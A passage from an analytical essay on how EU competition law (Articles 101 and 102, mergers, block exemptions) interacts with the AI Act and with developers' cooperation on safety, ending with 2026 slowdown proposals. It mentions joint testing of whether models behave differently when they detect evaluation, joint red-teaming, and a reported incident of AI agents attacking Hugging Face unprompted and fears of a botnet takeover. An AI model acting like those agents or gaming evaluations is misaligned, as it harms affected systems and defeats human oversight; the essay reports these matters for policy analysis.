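The Court's wording is broad enough to include safety rules. It said that a competition authority may need to examine compliance with "rules other than those relating to competition law", and gave data protection as an example. In *Competing European Values under the Spotlight of the AI Act*, De Gregorio and Ribera Martínez (2024) think the reasoning extends to rules on AI. Van de Waerdt suggests that environmental law could play the same role where environmental performance matters to competition.

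The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. If three weeks of testing fell short of that duty, the dominant developer would have gained several months over rivals that obeyed the law. That time would then matter much as data did in *Meta*. The Commission's guidelines list first-mover advantage among the barriers that can keep competitors out.

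The Commission would still have to show that the extra months harmed competition. It might have a good case if the developer used that time to sign large customers to five-year contracts. If rivals released their models in the spring and customers switched freely, the developer could still have broken the AI Act, but the effect on competition would be slight.

Proving the breach could also be harder than in *Meta*. De Gregorio and Ribera Martínez point out that the AI Act depends on judgements about risk, which are open to interpretation. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether three weeks of largely automated testing is enough. If it is enough, the Commission has no breach to cite as evidence of abuse.

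Consultation would also work differently. National authorities enforce the GDPR, whereas the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission, so the Commission's competition officials would be consulting colleagues. That should be quicker, but it provides less of an independent check than the Bundeskartellamt faced when it consulted Germany's privacy regulators.

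### The Treaty's wider aims

Articles 9 and 12 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union require the EU to take human health and consumer protection into account in all its policies, including competition policy. Article 7 requires the EU to keep those policies consistent with one another, but it also confines the EU to the powers that the Treaties give it, so a general aim cannot create a new offence.

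Such aims can still influence which cases the Commission takes up and how it reads an ambiguous rule. It could, for example, put an investigation of a developer that cut its testing ahead of a dispute about the price of office software. Cunha Rodrigues (2025), who heads Portugal's competition authority, argues in *Crafting the Regulatory Ecosystem for AI* that competition agencies can "nudge the behaviour of firms" in ways that support other public policies. He cites the cooperation required in *Meta* as an example.

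De Gregorio and Ribera Martínez are more cautious. In *Google Android*, the General Court linked consumers' interest in having several sources of information to plurality in a democratic society. A Commission policy brief later cited the judgment to support the view that competition law can pursue broader objectives. The two scholars reply that the court made the remark while analysing particular abuses by Google. They worry that officials could invoke "European values" to get around legal standards and procedural safeguards.

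Public aims can count for more under Article 101 than under Article 102, because Article 101 allows exemptions and, under the *Wouters* case law, some restrictions that serve a legitimate objective. In an Article 102 case against the developer, public aims would mostly support an argument the Commission had already made on other grounds.

### Public security in mergers

Although the Commission has sole power over large mergers, Article 21(4) of the Merger Regulation lets member states take measures to protect legitimate interests that the regulation does not cover. The article recognises three such interests: public security, the plurality of the media, and the prudential rules for banks and insurers. A government that wants to protect anything else must first notify the Commission, which has 25 working days to decide whether the interest is compatible with EU law.

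Suppose the dominant developer wanted to buy a French company that supplies AI systems to the armed forces. France could use Article 21(4) to block the purchase or attach conditions on public-security grounds, even if the Commission had cleared it. But no government can use the article to approve a merger that the Commission has prohibited, even if it believes the combined company would be more careful.

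France's measures would have to be proportionate and respect the rest of EU law. In other areas, the Court of Justice has allowed governments to rely on public security only against a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. A risk that foreign spies could steal a military model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, would probably qualify, but a general fear that the buyer tests its models too briefly might not. France could not use Article 21(4) against a developer that cuts its testing without buying another company.

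Hungary and the Commission have already clashed over the exception. In 2021 Hungary vetoed the Austrian insurer VIG's purchase of the Hungarian business of Aegon, a Dutch competitor. The Commission decided in February 2022 that the veto breached Article 21, partly because it doubted that Hungary was really protecting a legitimate interest. By then VIG had already agreed to let a Hungarian state company take a 45% stake.

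### The precautionary principle

Competition authorities usually weigh two mistakes against each other: banning harmless conduct and allowing harmful conduct. In its simplest form, the calculation says that an authority should intervene if

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*,

where *p* is the probability that the conduct is harmful, *L* is the cost of wrongly allowing it and *B* is the cost of wrongly banning it. This is the same as *p* > *B*/(*B* + *L*). If the two mistakes are equally costly, the authority should act when harm is more likely than not. If wrongly allowing the conduct costs nine times as much, a 10% probability is enough.

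Lianos, in *Synthetic futures and competition law* (2025), argues that such calculations can fail for AI because nobody knows *p*, and sometimes nobody can list the possible outcomes. Feedback between markets can also make a rare event extremely harmful and irreversible. He therefore recommends the precautionary principle, under which an authority may act against a serious threat before it has full scientific evidence. The Treaty mentions it only for environmental policy, but the EU courts have also applied it to public health.

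In Lianos's account, how strongly an authority should respond depends on what it knows about the possible outcomes. If it doesn't know them and containing them would be impossible or very costly, it may need to prohibit the activity. If it knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, it can identify the riskier categories of conduct and require companies to prove that their conduct in those categories is harmless. If it knows both, it can assess each case in the usual way, perhaps with a higher standard of evidence. It should introduce remedies in steps so that it can learn from each one.

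Lianos notes that a competition authority can rely on potential effects, although the Court of Justice rejects purely hypothetical ones. According to White & Case, the Commission's guidelines contain presumptions that a dominant company has to rebut with its own evidence.

Lianos's argument covers only threats to competition. He mentions in passing that existential threats may also call for a precautionary approach, but does not claim that competition authorities should prevent them. In the example of the dominant developer, the Commission could use his argument to act before a few months' lead became permanent, but not to treat possible misuse of the model as harm to competition.

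Extending Lianos's argument to safety could also produce contradictory advice. A precautionary authority that fears permanent monopoly would act early to keep more developers at the frontier. If the race model of Armstrong and his colleagues is right, that could raise the risk of a disaster. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a related criticism, that a strong precautionary principle leads to paralysis. Lianos replies that authorities should count the benefits lost by intervening as a possible harm. They could count a faster race in the same way, but they would need estimates of risk that they lack.

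### Objections to counting safety

Companies need to know in advance what is illegal, especially when fines can be so large. Abbott (2026) complains in *Competing Too Well* that the Commission's guidelines already leave it considerable room to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful. A vague duty to be safe would make this worse. Dominic Divivier, a partner at the law firm Freshfields, points out that the guidelines cannot expand companies' liability and that the EU courts have the final say. This is some reassurance, though a judgment can take years. It would be better to rely on specific duties in the AI Act, which apply to the company anyway and are far more predictable than an authority's own idea of adequate testing.

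Another problem is that competition authorities employ mainly lawyers and economists, few of whom can judge whether a model would help someone attack a power grid. Cunha Rodrigues replies that the authorities have studied digital markets for years and are now building knowledge of AI. But that knowledge is mostly about how companies exclude rivals, not about safety. The duty to consult other regulators is a more convincing reply where one of them has examined the risk. An authority that treats safety as an aspect of quality has no such duty and could easily get the technical question wrong.

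Governments may also use safety as a pretext, for instance to protect a national champion or to punish an unpopular foreign company. Ban warns more generally that using competition law to enforce other rules could make it a tool for aims it was never meant to serve. Her reality check would help by requiring proof of harm to competition in every case. Court review also helps, but the Hungarian insurance case shows that a company may give in long before a court rules against the government.

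These objections are strongest when an authority judges a remote risk itself, and much weaker when a safety regulator has already found a breach that gave the company a competitive advantage. In that case, however, a law already deals with the danger.

### What competition law adds to the AI Act

The AI Act is the more direct way to deal with the developer that cut its testing. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

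Other parts of the law have changed. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that amendments approved in June set a deadline of 2 December 2026 for certain measures to identify AI-generated content and clarified when the AI Office supervises an AI system whose developer also made the underlying model. The main duties for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select staff, now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

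| | AI Act | Article 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Providers and professional users of AI systems, and providers of general-purpose models, whatever their market share | Dominant undertakings |
| When it applies | Before release and while the product remains on the market | While the company is dominant; authorities usually act after the conduct has begun |
| Main duties | For models with systemic risk: evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity | Do not distort competition or exploit customers |
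| Highest fine, as a share of worldwide turnover | 7% for prohibited practices; 3% for providers of general-purpose models | 10% |
| Other measures | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the product | Orders to end the abuse, interim measures and binding commitments |

Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask for access to a model, test it and have it withdrawn, without first defining a market. If a company simply failed to test its model, applying Article 102 as well would mainly add delay and the possibility of a larger fine. According to the Commission's guidelines, a company can face two sets of penalties for the same facts only if the overlap is predictable, the authorities coordinate closely, and the combined penalties fit the seriousness of the offences.

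Competition law is more useful for protecting safety above the legal minimum. Suppose the dominant developer satisfies the AI Act with three weeks of testing, while a smaller rival spends four months and sells a more reliable model. Article 102 may stop the dominant developer from shutting that rival out of cloud services or office software, which the AI Act does not do. Competition law can therefore protect customers' chance to choose a model safer than the law requires, if they can recognise it and want it.

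Competition law can also counteract a side effect of safety regulation. De Gregorio and Ribera Martínez warn that the AI Act may strengthen large companies, because they can more easily afford to work out what its complicated rules require. If this leaves fewer developers, it becomes more important to stop them from excluding one another.

Under Article 74(2) of the AI Act, the national authorities that check AI systems on the market must tell the Commission and the relevant national competition authorities every year about anything they have found that may be of interest for enforcing competition law. This could matter a great deal, because the reporting authorities can demand documents and training data for high-risk systems and, when other checks have proved insufficient, source code. A competition authority normally needs to suspect a breach of its own rules before it can ask for such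 material.

The yearly report that Article 74(2) requires from these authorities could arrive after a developer has replaced the model it concerns. An early draft of the law would have required them to report without delay. They will also have less to report until the main duties for high-risk systems begin. The reporting duty covers their checks on AI systems, and the Act contains no equally explicit duty for the AI Office when it supervises general-purpose models. Article 74(2) also does not require a competition authority to tell the AI Office what it finds in an investigation, such as an email about shortened safety tests.

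## When AI developers may work together on safety

Some leading AI developers already cooperate on safety. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information (Felstead, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). The same year, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour. Felstead suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that they may have tested only models that were already public because they feared regulators would object to anything more.

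In the EU, Article 101 limits how AI developers may cooperate on safety. An authority asks whether the companies have coordinated, then whether their coordination restricts competition and, if it does, whether the benefits justify an exemption.

### Whether there is an agreement

Article 101 applies only when companies act together, so it does not cover a developer that decides on its own to test a model for another three months. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023), an agreement exists when companies have expressed a common will to cooperate, even without a contract. A concerted practice requires contact between competitors, later conduct on the market, and a causal link between the two.

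If the research director of one developer tells her counterpart at another that her company will hold back its next model until the autumn, and the second company then delays its own, that could well be a concerted practice. EU courts presume that a company that stays active on the market uses what it learns from a competitor, so the second company would have to show that it did not use the information. There would be no coordination if the first company had published its safety policy and the second had copied it on its own initiative.

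Developers cannot avoid Article 101 by acting through the Frontier Model Forum, because the article also covers decisions by associations of companies. If the AI Office urged developers to adopt a joint safety policy, they would still be liable for what they agreed, unless the law or a public authority required them to act as they did.

### Whether it restricts competition

The European Commission accepts that "restriction by object", the category for agreements that are harmful by nature, should be interpreted narrowly. An authority must consider the agreement's terms, its aims, and its economic and legal context. But an agreement can fall into this category even if the Commission has never dealt with a similar one, so developers cannot rely on the novelty of AI to keep their agreements out of it.

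A good motive can matter, but it is not a complete defence. Under the guidelines, if companies show that an agreement's main aim is sustainability, and this raises reasonable doubt about whether the agreement is harmful by nature, the authority must examine its effects. This does not help companies that use the aim to disguise price-fixing or a limit on output or innovation. It is uncertain whether AI safety counts as sustainability, but an authority would have to consider a genuine safety aim as part of the context either way.

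To assess an agreement's effects, the authority compares the market with how it would probably have looked without the agreement. It looks for appreciable negative effects on prices, output, quality, variety or innovation. If three developers agree to run a two-week test that each would have run anyway, the agreement doesn't delay any releases. If they agree to a test that adds two months to every release, customers wait longer for better models, and the authority would have to consider how much that matters.

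An agreement between competitors whose combined market share is no more than 10% generally does not restrict competition appreciably, unless it is a restriction by object. Leading developers' combined share would probably be higher, but this creates no presumption against them. Cooperation is also generally lawful if the companies could not have carried out the project separately. For example, three small developers might share a secure laboratory for testing whether their models can help someone make a pathogen, because none could afford one alone.

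A lawful project can include a restriction that it could not work without. Lawyers call this an ancillary restraint. A duty to keep the pathogen tests secret would probably qualify. A restriction doesn't qualify just because the project would be harder or less profitable without it.

### The four conditions for an exemption

Article 101(3) can save an agreement that restricts competition. The companies have to prove that it meets all four of the following conditions.

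1. The agreement produces real gains, such as better products or technical progress. The European Commission requires these to be objective, concrete and verifiable. "AI will be safer" would not be enough, but evidence that a test finds dangerous faults that the developers' own tests miss might be.
2. Each restriction is indispensable, meaning that no practical and less restrictive method would achieve the same gains.
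3. Consumers receive a fair share of the gains. As under Article 102, these are the product's customers, and on the whole they must end up no worse off.
4. The companies do not gain the power to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. An agreement can cover a whole industry and still meet this condition if its members go on competing vigorously on something important, such as price.

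The AI Act makes the second condition harder to meet because it already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. According to the guidelines, companies do not need a restrictive agreement to do what the law requires each of them to do individually. An agreement may still be indispensable if it sets a substantially higher standard than the law does, or if it lets companies meet the legal standard faster or more cheaply and the law allows this.

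### Legitimate aims after the *Super League* judgment

An agreement can also escape the prohibition in another way. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice held that a Dutch bar rule stopping lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants did not breach what is now Article 101. The rule restricted competition, but the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), the Court applied similar reasoning to anti-doping rules in sport.

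Under this doctrine, a restriction can fall outside Article 101 if it pursues a legitimate public aim, is necessary for that aim and goes no further than it must. Preventing an AI disaster is a legitimate aim. The companies would not have to show that their customers receive a fair share of the benefits, which makes the doctrine attractive for agreements that protect people who never use AI.

The Court limited the *Wouters* doctrine considerably in December 2023, in *European Superleague Company* (C-333/21). The case concerned rules that let the football bodies FIFA and UEFA refuse to approve new competitions between clubs and punish those who took part. The Court held that the doctrine cannot justify a restriction by object, which can be exempted only under Article 101(3).

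The *Wouters* doctrine might still protect a Frontier Model Forum rule that required every member to employ biosecurity specialists, because it would be hard to call such a rule harmful to competition by nature. This is uncertain, since the leading cases involved professional and sporting bodies that regulate their members' conduct, and a group of technology companies has a weaker claim to that role. A rule that fixed release dates would probably be a restriction by object, so the doctrine would not apply, however serious the danger the rule was meant to prevent.

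### Joint research

Developers do not always have to argue the four conditions one by one, because a block exemption automatically exempts any agreement in a given category that meets set requirements. The block exemption for research and development, Regulation 2023/1066, runs from 1 July 2023 to 30 June 2035, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new block exemption regulation and horizontal guidelines on research development agreements* (2023).

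The EU's block exemption for research and development defines research to include technical testing of products and processes. Two AI developers could use it for a joint project to check whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. They would have to give each other access to the final results. If they do not exploit the results jointly, the European Commission (2023) also expects them to share any earlier know-how that is indispensable for using the results, without charging so much that access becomes impractical.

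To qualify for the exemption, partners that compete must have a combined share of no more than 25% of the relevant market when they make the agreement. That market covers the products and technologies that the research could improve or replace. Partners that do not compete face no such threshold while the research lasts. If they exploit the results jointly, the exemption continues for seven years after the first sale in the EU. The exemption is not available to any partners that fix prices, limit output or forbid each other to do unrelated research.

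The threshold makes the regulation most useful to smaller developers, while the most dangerous models may come from larger ones. Agreements above 25% are not automatically unlawful, but the companies have to assess each one individually.

### Whether AI safety counts as sustainability

The 2023 guidelines contain a chapter on sustainability agreements between competitors. The European Commission describes sustainable development as society's ability to use today's resources without compromising future generations' ability to meet their needs. The chapter's examples of sustainability goals include cutting pollution, upholding human rights, protecting animals, and "fostering resilient infrastructure and innovation". The list does not mention AI or accident prevention, but it is explicitly not exhaustive.

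The case for including AI safety in the sustainability chapter is fairly good. The Commission explains that companies and consumers often ignore the harm their choices do to others, and that cooperation can correct this where regulation does not. This is also the main economic argument for cooperation on AI safety. An AI disaster could affect future generations. But almost any product rule protects somebody, so the chapter would have no clear limits if every safety measure counted as sustainability. Developers would have a stronger case with a specific aim close to the chapter's listed examples, such as protecting power grids from AI-assisted attacks.

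The classification matters partly because the chapter offers some protection for common standards, which are unlikely to harm competition appreciably if they meet six requirements. The procedure for setting the standard must be transparent and open to all interested competitors. Companies that do not want to take part must not be pressured to comply. Those that do take part must be free to go beyond the standard. They may exchange only the sensitive information that the standard requires. Other companies must be able to adopt it later on fair terms. Finally, the standard must either cause no significant rise in price or fall in quality, or cover companies with no more than 20% of any affected market. A cheap test could therefore qualify even if every leading developer used it.

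This protection does not cover agreements that limit the output of the products concerned. The guidelines also treat an agreement to do no more than the law requires as a restriction by object. This rule comes from a case about car emissions.

### How the washing-machine decision counted benefits

The best-known precedent for counting benefits to society is *CECED*, a Commission decision published in 2000 and named after the European association of household appliance makers. Producers and importers with over 95% of European washing-machine sales had agreed to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient models, with a few exceptions. The agreement reduced choice and made the cheapest machines more expensive, but the Commission exempted it.

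The Commission first estimated that buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills in 9 to 40 months, depending mostly on how often they washed and what they paid for power. It then valued the pollution that the agreement would prevent at €41 to €61 per tonne of carbon dioxide and much more per tonne of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. The benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. The Commission added that these benefits would have given consumers a fair share even if individual buyers had saved nothing.

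The 2023 guidelines are stricter, counting benefits to society only if the product's customers largely overlap with the people who benefit, and the customers' own share outweighs the harm to them. The European Commission gives the example of drivers, who breathe the cleaner air that results from less polluting fuel. But Europeans who buy clothes made of sustainable cotton do not benefit from the cleaner water where the cotton grows. Their willingness to pay more for such clothes can still count as a benefit to them.

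The difference could decide an AI case. Suppose a common test costs European customers €200 million a year and reduces the yearly probability of a disaster that would cost Europe €1 trillion by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit is

0.001 × €1 trillion = €1 billion,

or five times the cost. On the reasoning in *CECED*, that would be ample. Under the guidelines, only the customers' part counts. If they would bear 30% of the damage, their benefit is €300 million and the agreement passes. If the test reduces the probability by only 0.05 points, their benefit falls to €150 million and the agreement fails, although society as a whole still gains €300 million after costs.

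These figures are invented, and real developers would struggle to produce reliable ones. In *CECED*, the Commission could measure electricity use and consult studies of pollution damage, but nobody has a comparable record of AI disasters. Where data are lacking, the guidelines allow other evidence if it shows a clear benefit to customers, and they give particular weight to reports by public authorities and recognised academic organisations. A finding by the AI Office that a test reliably detects dangerous behaviour would therefore help the developers much more than their own estimate of the risk.

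### Fourteen forms of cooperation

*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines fourteen proposals for cooperation between AI developers. It uses the Commission's 2011 guidelines and 2010 research exemption. The Commission replaced both in 2023, but the main principles have changed little. The analysis suggests roughly the following ranking.

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Main concern or safeguard |
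|---|---|---|
| Audits by an independent body | Lower | The auditor must not pass secrets between rivals |
| Rewards for reporting bias or safety flaws | Lower | Reports should contain only what explains the flaw |
| Common benchmarks | Lower | Every developer needs fair access |
| Common audit trails, which record how a system was built and used | Lower | The standard should not favour one supplier's software |
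| Shared practices for secure enclaves, which isolate sensitive computing | Lower | Chip makers and AI developers usually do not compete |
| Windfall clause | Lower | Each company should make its promise separately |
| Incident sharing | Medium | Recent technical details may reveal a rival's plans |
| Joint red-teaming, or simulated attacks | Medium | Testers may learn how a rival's system works |
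| Monitoring one another's development | Medium | An independent monitor could usually do it instead |
| Reporting the computing power used in projects | Medium | The figures reveal an important cost |
| Lending staff to a rival | Medium | It is hard to stop them from sharing too much |
| Norms for publishing research and releasing models | Lower if advisory, higher if binding | A binding norm may limit output |
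| Giving rivals advance notice of research or releases | Higher | Rivals may agree on a delay |
| Assist clause | Higher | One developer stops competing with another |

In most of these cases, Hua and Belfield recommend that each company either act alone or work through an independent body. They conclude that competition law should not be an insurmountable obstacle. That seems right for audits and benchmarks, but the conclusion is less reassuring for the more ambitious proposals, because some of the safeguards remove much of the cooperation that was supposed to reduce the danger.

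### The assist clause

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. The charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The promise would typically apply once the project has a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. It is meant to prevent a race in the late stages of AGI development that leaves developers no time for precautions.

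A promise that OpenAI made on its own does not breach Article 101. But if it persuaded rivals to make the same promise, the companies might immediately have an unlawful agreement, even if none of them ever acted on it. Companies can also coordinate through public statements. Hua and Belfield mention an investigation that ended in 2016, in which the Commission was concerned that container shipping companies were signalling their intentions to one another by announcing price increases.

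Carrying out the promise creates a separate problem. OpenAI could argue that it was acting alone if it merely slowed its own research, but Felstead points out that assisting a rival is different because the rival presumably has to consent. The two companies might describe their work as joint research, but the leading project could easily push them over the 25% threshold. Without the block exemption, they would have to prove that less racing makes AI safer, while competition authorities usually assume that rivalry improves products.

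Hua and Belfield propose several safeguards. Each developer should adopt the clause independently and avoid asking others to follow. If two developers cooperate, they should start early, combine complementary skills, and move the assisting company's staff to safety research instead of closing its operations. They should also leave enough strong competitors outside the arrangement.

This last safeguard conflicts with the clause's purpose. If all five leading developers joined the agreement, the race would stop, but the agreement would probably fail the fourth condition of Article 101(3). An agreement between only two of them would be easier to defend because three rivals would remain, but the race would continue. Hua and Belfield acknowledge the conflict and recommend a compromise that dampens the race without ending it, though nobody knows whether such a compromise exists.

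### The windfall clause

A company that adopts a windfall clause promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous, for example above $1 trillion a year. The aim is to spread the gains from AI more widely. If the company makes this promise to a charitable trust that sells nothing, Article 101 does not apply, because the company has made no agreement with another undertaking.

Developers may refuse to sign a commitment to give away part of their profits unless their rivals sign too. Article 101 would cover a side agreement between them, which could restrict competition if it gave them a reason to sell less. Whether it does depends on how the contribution is calculated. Suppose a company has to give away 20% of all its profits once they pass $1 trillion. With profits of $1.1 trillion it would keep $880 billion, less than the nearly $1 trillion it would keep by stopping just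 below the threshold. If the 20% applied only to the excess, it would give away $20 billion and keep $1.08 trillion, so it would still gain by growing.

Hua and Belfield therefore favour a levy on the excess, with rates that rise in steps. They also suggest that companies' articles of association should require them to honour the clause, so that directors who tried to avoid it would breach their duties. They consider the overall risk low, partly because an authority would struggle to prove that companies were holding back sales to avoid a distant obligation.

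### Exchanging information

Competitors that know each other's plans can coordinate without an explicit agreement. The Commission's guidelines therefore treat some exchanges of information as restrictions by object, including those about future prices, production capacity, commercial strategy and product features that matter to customers. The expected abilities of an unreleased model could easily belong in that last category.

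Other exchanges require a closer look. Hua and Belfield explain that information is riskier to share if it is secret, recent and about a single company, and if the companies sharing it make up much of the market. Useful safety information often meets all these conditions. A warning about a fault in last month's model is more useful than an anonymous average from three years ago, but it may also reveal how the model works.

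The main solution is an independent body that collects the details and gives AI developers only what they need. It has to do more than pass information between them, because an intermediary can also break competition law. The consultancy AC-Treuhand did so by helping chemical companies run a cartel, although it did not sell chemicals. Where only a competitor has the expertise to examine a model, the developers can use a small "clean team". Its members have no role in pricing or product strategy and may use what they learn only for safety.

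Hua and Belfield are more worried about "heads-up" arrangements, in which a developer tells rivals about a planned release so that they can raise safety concerns. The rivals learn its plans and can press for a delay. Sending the model to an outside reviewer that applies published criteria would be safer.

### Setting common standards

Competition authorities generally favour common standards because they help customers compare products, but they worry when large companies use a standard to exclude others. According to Hua and Belfield, a standard normally falls outside Article 101 if anyone affected can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, companies remain free to use something else, and access is fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory. The 2023 guidelines keep these principles.

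The paper applied them to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaign groups. It praised the Partnership's public consultations and free, voluntary standards, but found its decision-making hard to follow. It recommended that the Partnership publish its procedure and explain how it uses consultation responses.

Norms for publishing research are more difficult. A checklist that helps researchers spot dangerous findings is unlikely to be a problem. An agreement not to publish certain research or release certain models may be a restriction by object, and large companies could use it against a newcomer. Hua and Belfield recommend milder measures where these would work, such as removing dangerous passages or sharing the research only with approved people. This is sensible for a paper that contains one hazardous method, but it helps less with a model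 whose dangerous abilities are hard to separate from its useful ones.

### The American comparison

Felstead's two papers are about US antitrust law, and his conclusions do not apply directly in Europe. American courts condemn some agreements outright and judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against their harms. EU law has no general balancing test of this kind. Once an authority has shown that an agreement restricts competition, the companies must prove that it meets all four conditions of Article 101(3).

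The list of useful projects is much the same in Europe and the United States. Felstead discusses joint testing, sharing information about incidents, shared computing power and common standards, as well as agreements to pause development. He argues that legal uncertainty alone can deter lawful cooperation.

Some of Felstead's remedies address gaps specific to the US. The US authorities withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and he wants them to issue new ones that protect safety research. The EU has had detailed guidelines throughout. He also proposes that Congress extend an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats so that it covers risks from frontier AI. The EU has no equally broad exemption to extend, though its research exemption already gives joint tests some protection.

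### A worked example

Suppose three developers together make 42% of sales of frontier models to European businesses. They want to share incident reports and adopt a common test to run on models before release. Their first draft agreement has eight clauses.

| Draft clause | Likely result | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Send the other two a full technical log of every serious incident within three days | Risky | Send the log to an independent body, which passes on the fault, its cause and the fix |
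| 2. Include the release date and expected abilities of the next model | Fails | Delete the clause |
| 3. Develop tests for biological misuse and loss of control, and publish them | Passes | Invite other developers and outside experts to take part |
| 4. Run the tests before each release and publish the results | Probably passes | Allow stricter or equally effective tests |
| 5. Release nothing until the other two approve the results | Fails | Let an independent laboratory review them, and let each developer decide for itself |
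| 6. Spend no more than two weeks on safety testing | Fails | Set a minimum instead of a maximum |
| 7. Add a 3% safety charge to all prices | Fails | Let each developer decide how to cover its costs |
| 8. Ask cloud companies to refuse developers that do not take part | Fails | Offer a label that any developer can earn |

Clause 1 has a legitimate purpose but goes too far. A full log may show how a developer trains its models, but rivals only need to know how to avoid the same accident. The independent body could publish less sensitive reports for everyone, including developers outside the group. Three days may be too long in an emergency, such as an attack spreading through several companies' systems, so the agreement should let security teams contact each other directly, but only about the attack.

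The research exemption probably does not protect clause 3, since the developers' 42% market share is well above the 25% limit. They might argue that the relevant market is testing tools, where their share could be smaller, but the tests could also improve the models themselves. Either way, the developers can rely on the ordinary rules for standards, because the process is open and anyone may use the result.

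Clause 4 needs the most careful assessment because a compulsory test costs money and could delay releases. If the test takes two weeks and each developer can run it alongside its other preparations, any effect on competition is probably small. If it adds two months, the developers should prepare a case under Article 101(3). They would need evidence that the test finds faults their own tests miss, that a voluntary test would not work because each developer would skip it under pressure, and that customers gain more from safer models than they lose by waiting. The developers would still compete on price, speed and most abilities. The test would also have to go beyond what the AI Act requires, or meet its requirements more cheaply or quickly.

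Clause 5 gives each developer a veto over its competitors' products. Using an independent laboratory removes the veto, but a developer could then ignore a bad result. Publishing the results would give developers a strong reason to act on them, since customers and the AI Office would see them. A binding promise to withhold any model that fails would be a form of slowdown agreement and carry much greater legal risk.

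The remaining clauses have little to do with safety. Clause 6 would stop a developer from being more careful than its rivals, clause 7 is price-fixing, and clause 8 pressures outsiders through their suppliers. Including them could also make an authority suspicious of the other clauses.

### How developers can get certainty

The appliance makers in *CECED* notified their agreement to the Commission and received a formal exemption. That system ended on 1 May 2004, when Regulation 1/2003 took effect. Companies now assess their own agreements, usually with expensive legal advice, and find out whether they were right only if an authority or court examines the agreement. Self-assessment is efficient for routine contracts but works less well for a new kind of agreement between companies that could face very large fines.

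Companies can ask the European Commission for a guidance letter on a novel or unresolved question. The plan they ask about must be real rather than hypothetical, but they need not have carried it out. The Commission specifically offers these letters for sustainability agreements. In July 2025 it issued letters to a group of car companies that wanted to negotiate technology licences jointly and to port operators that wanted to cooperate in buying battery-electric equipment. Neither letter concerned AI, but both show that competitors can describe a plan and get an answer.

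The Commission chooses which requests to answer. A letter from the Commission does not exempt companies from competition law, and the view it gives does not bind national authorities or courts. The Commission normally does not fine companies that relied on a letter in good faith, provided they described the facts accurately, but a customer could still sue them for damages.

Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003 lets the Commission formally decide, where the EU's public interest requires it, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, either because the agreement does not restrict competition or because it meets the four conditions. National authorities and courts cannot contradict such a decision. The regulation's preamble mentions new types of agreement that existing case law has not settled, and a pact on AI safety would fit that description well. But the Commission can act only on its own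 initiative, so developers can suggest a decision but not demand one. The Commission never used this power in the regulation's first twenty years.

Developers can therefore ask the Commission for guidance, contrary to claims in the press that Europe offers them nobody to ask, although they have no right to a binding answer. National authorities can also help. In 2022 the Dutch competition authority told Shell and TotalEnergies that it saw no objection to their plan to cooperate on storing carbon dioxide under the North Sea. The Commission can act quickly when it wants to. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it sent a comfort letter to a group of medicine makers that wanted to coordinate supplies to hospitals. The three developers in the example could take their redrafted agreement to the Commission before signing it, preferably with the test results and an opinion from an independent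 safety body.

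## Whether rivals may agree to slow AI development

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that progress was becoming too fast to be safe. A slowdown agreement, in which rival developers delay or limit the training or release of more capable models, would address this directly, but it is also the form of safety cooperation most likely to break competition law.

### The proposals of 2026

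In early June Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should set the rules, rather than private companies acting alone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The signatories include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

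On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called on the industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

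Amodei does not want to halt training. His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
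3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The second step is the one that raises a competition problem. Amodei acknowledges that some of this coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver. Governments would only have to permit the companies' discussions, not join them. A waiver from Washington would not change Article 101, and Amodei's essay, as Constantin points out, does not mention Europe.

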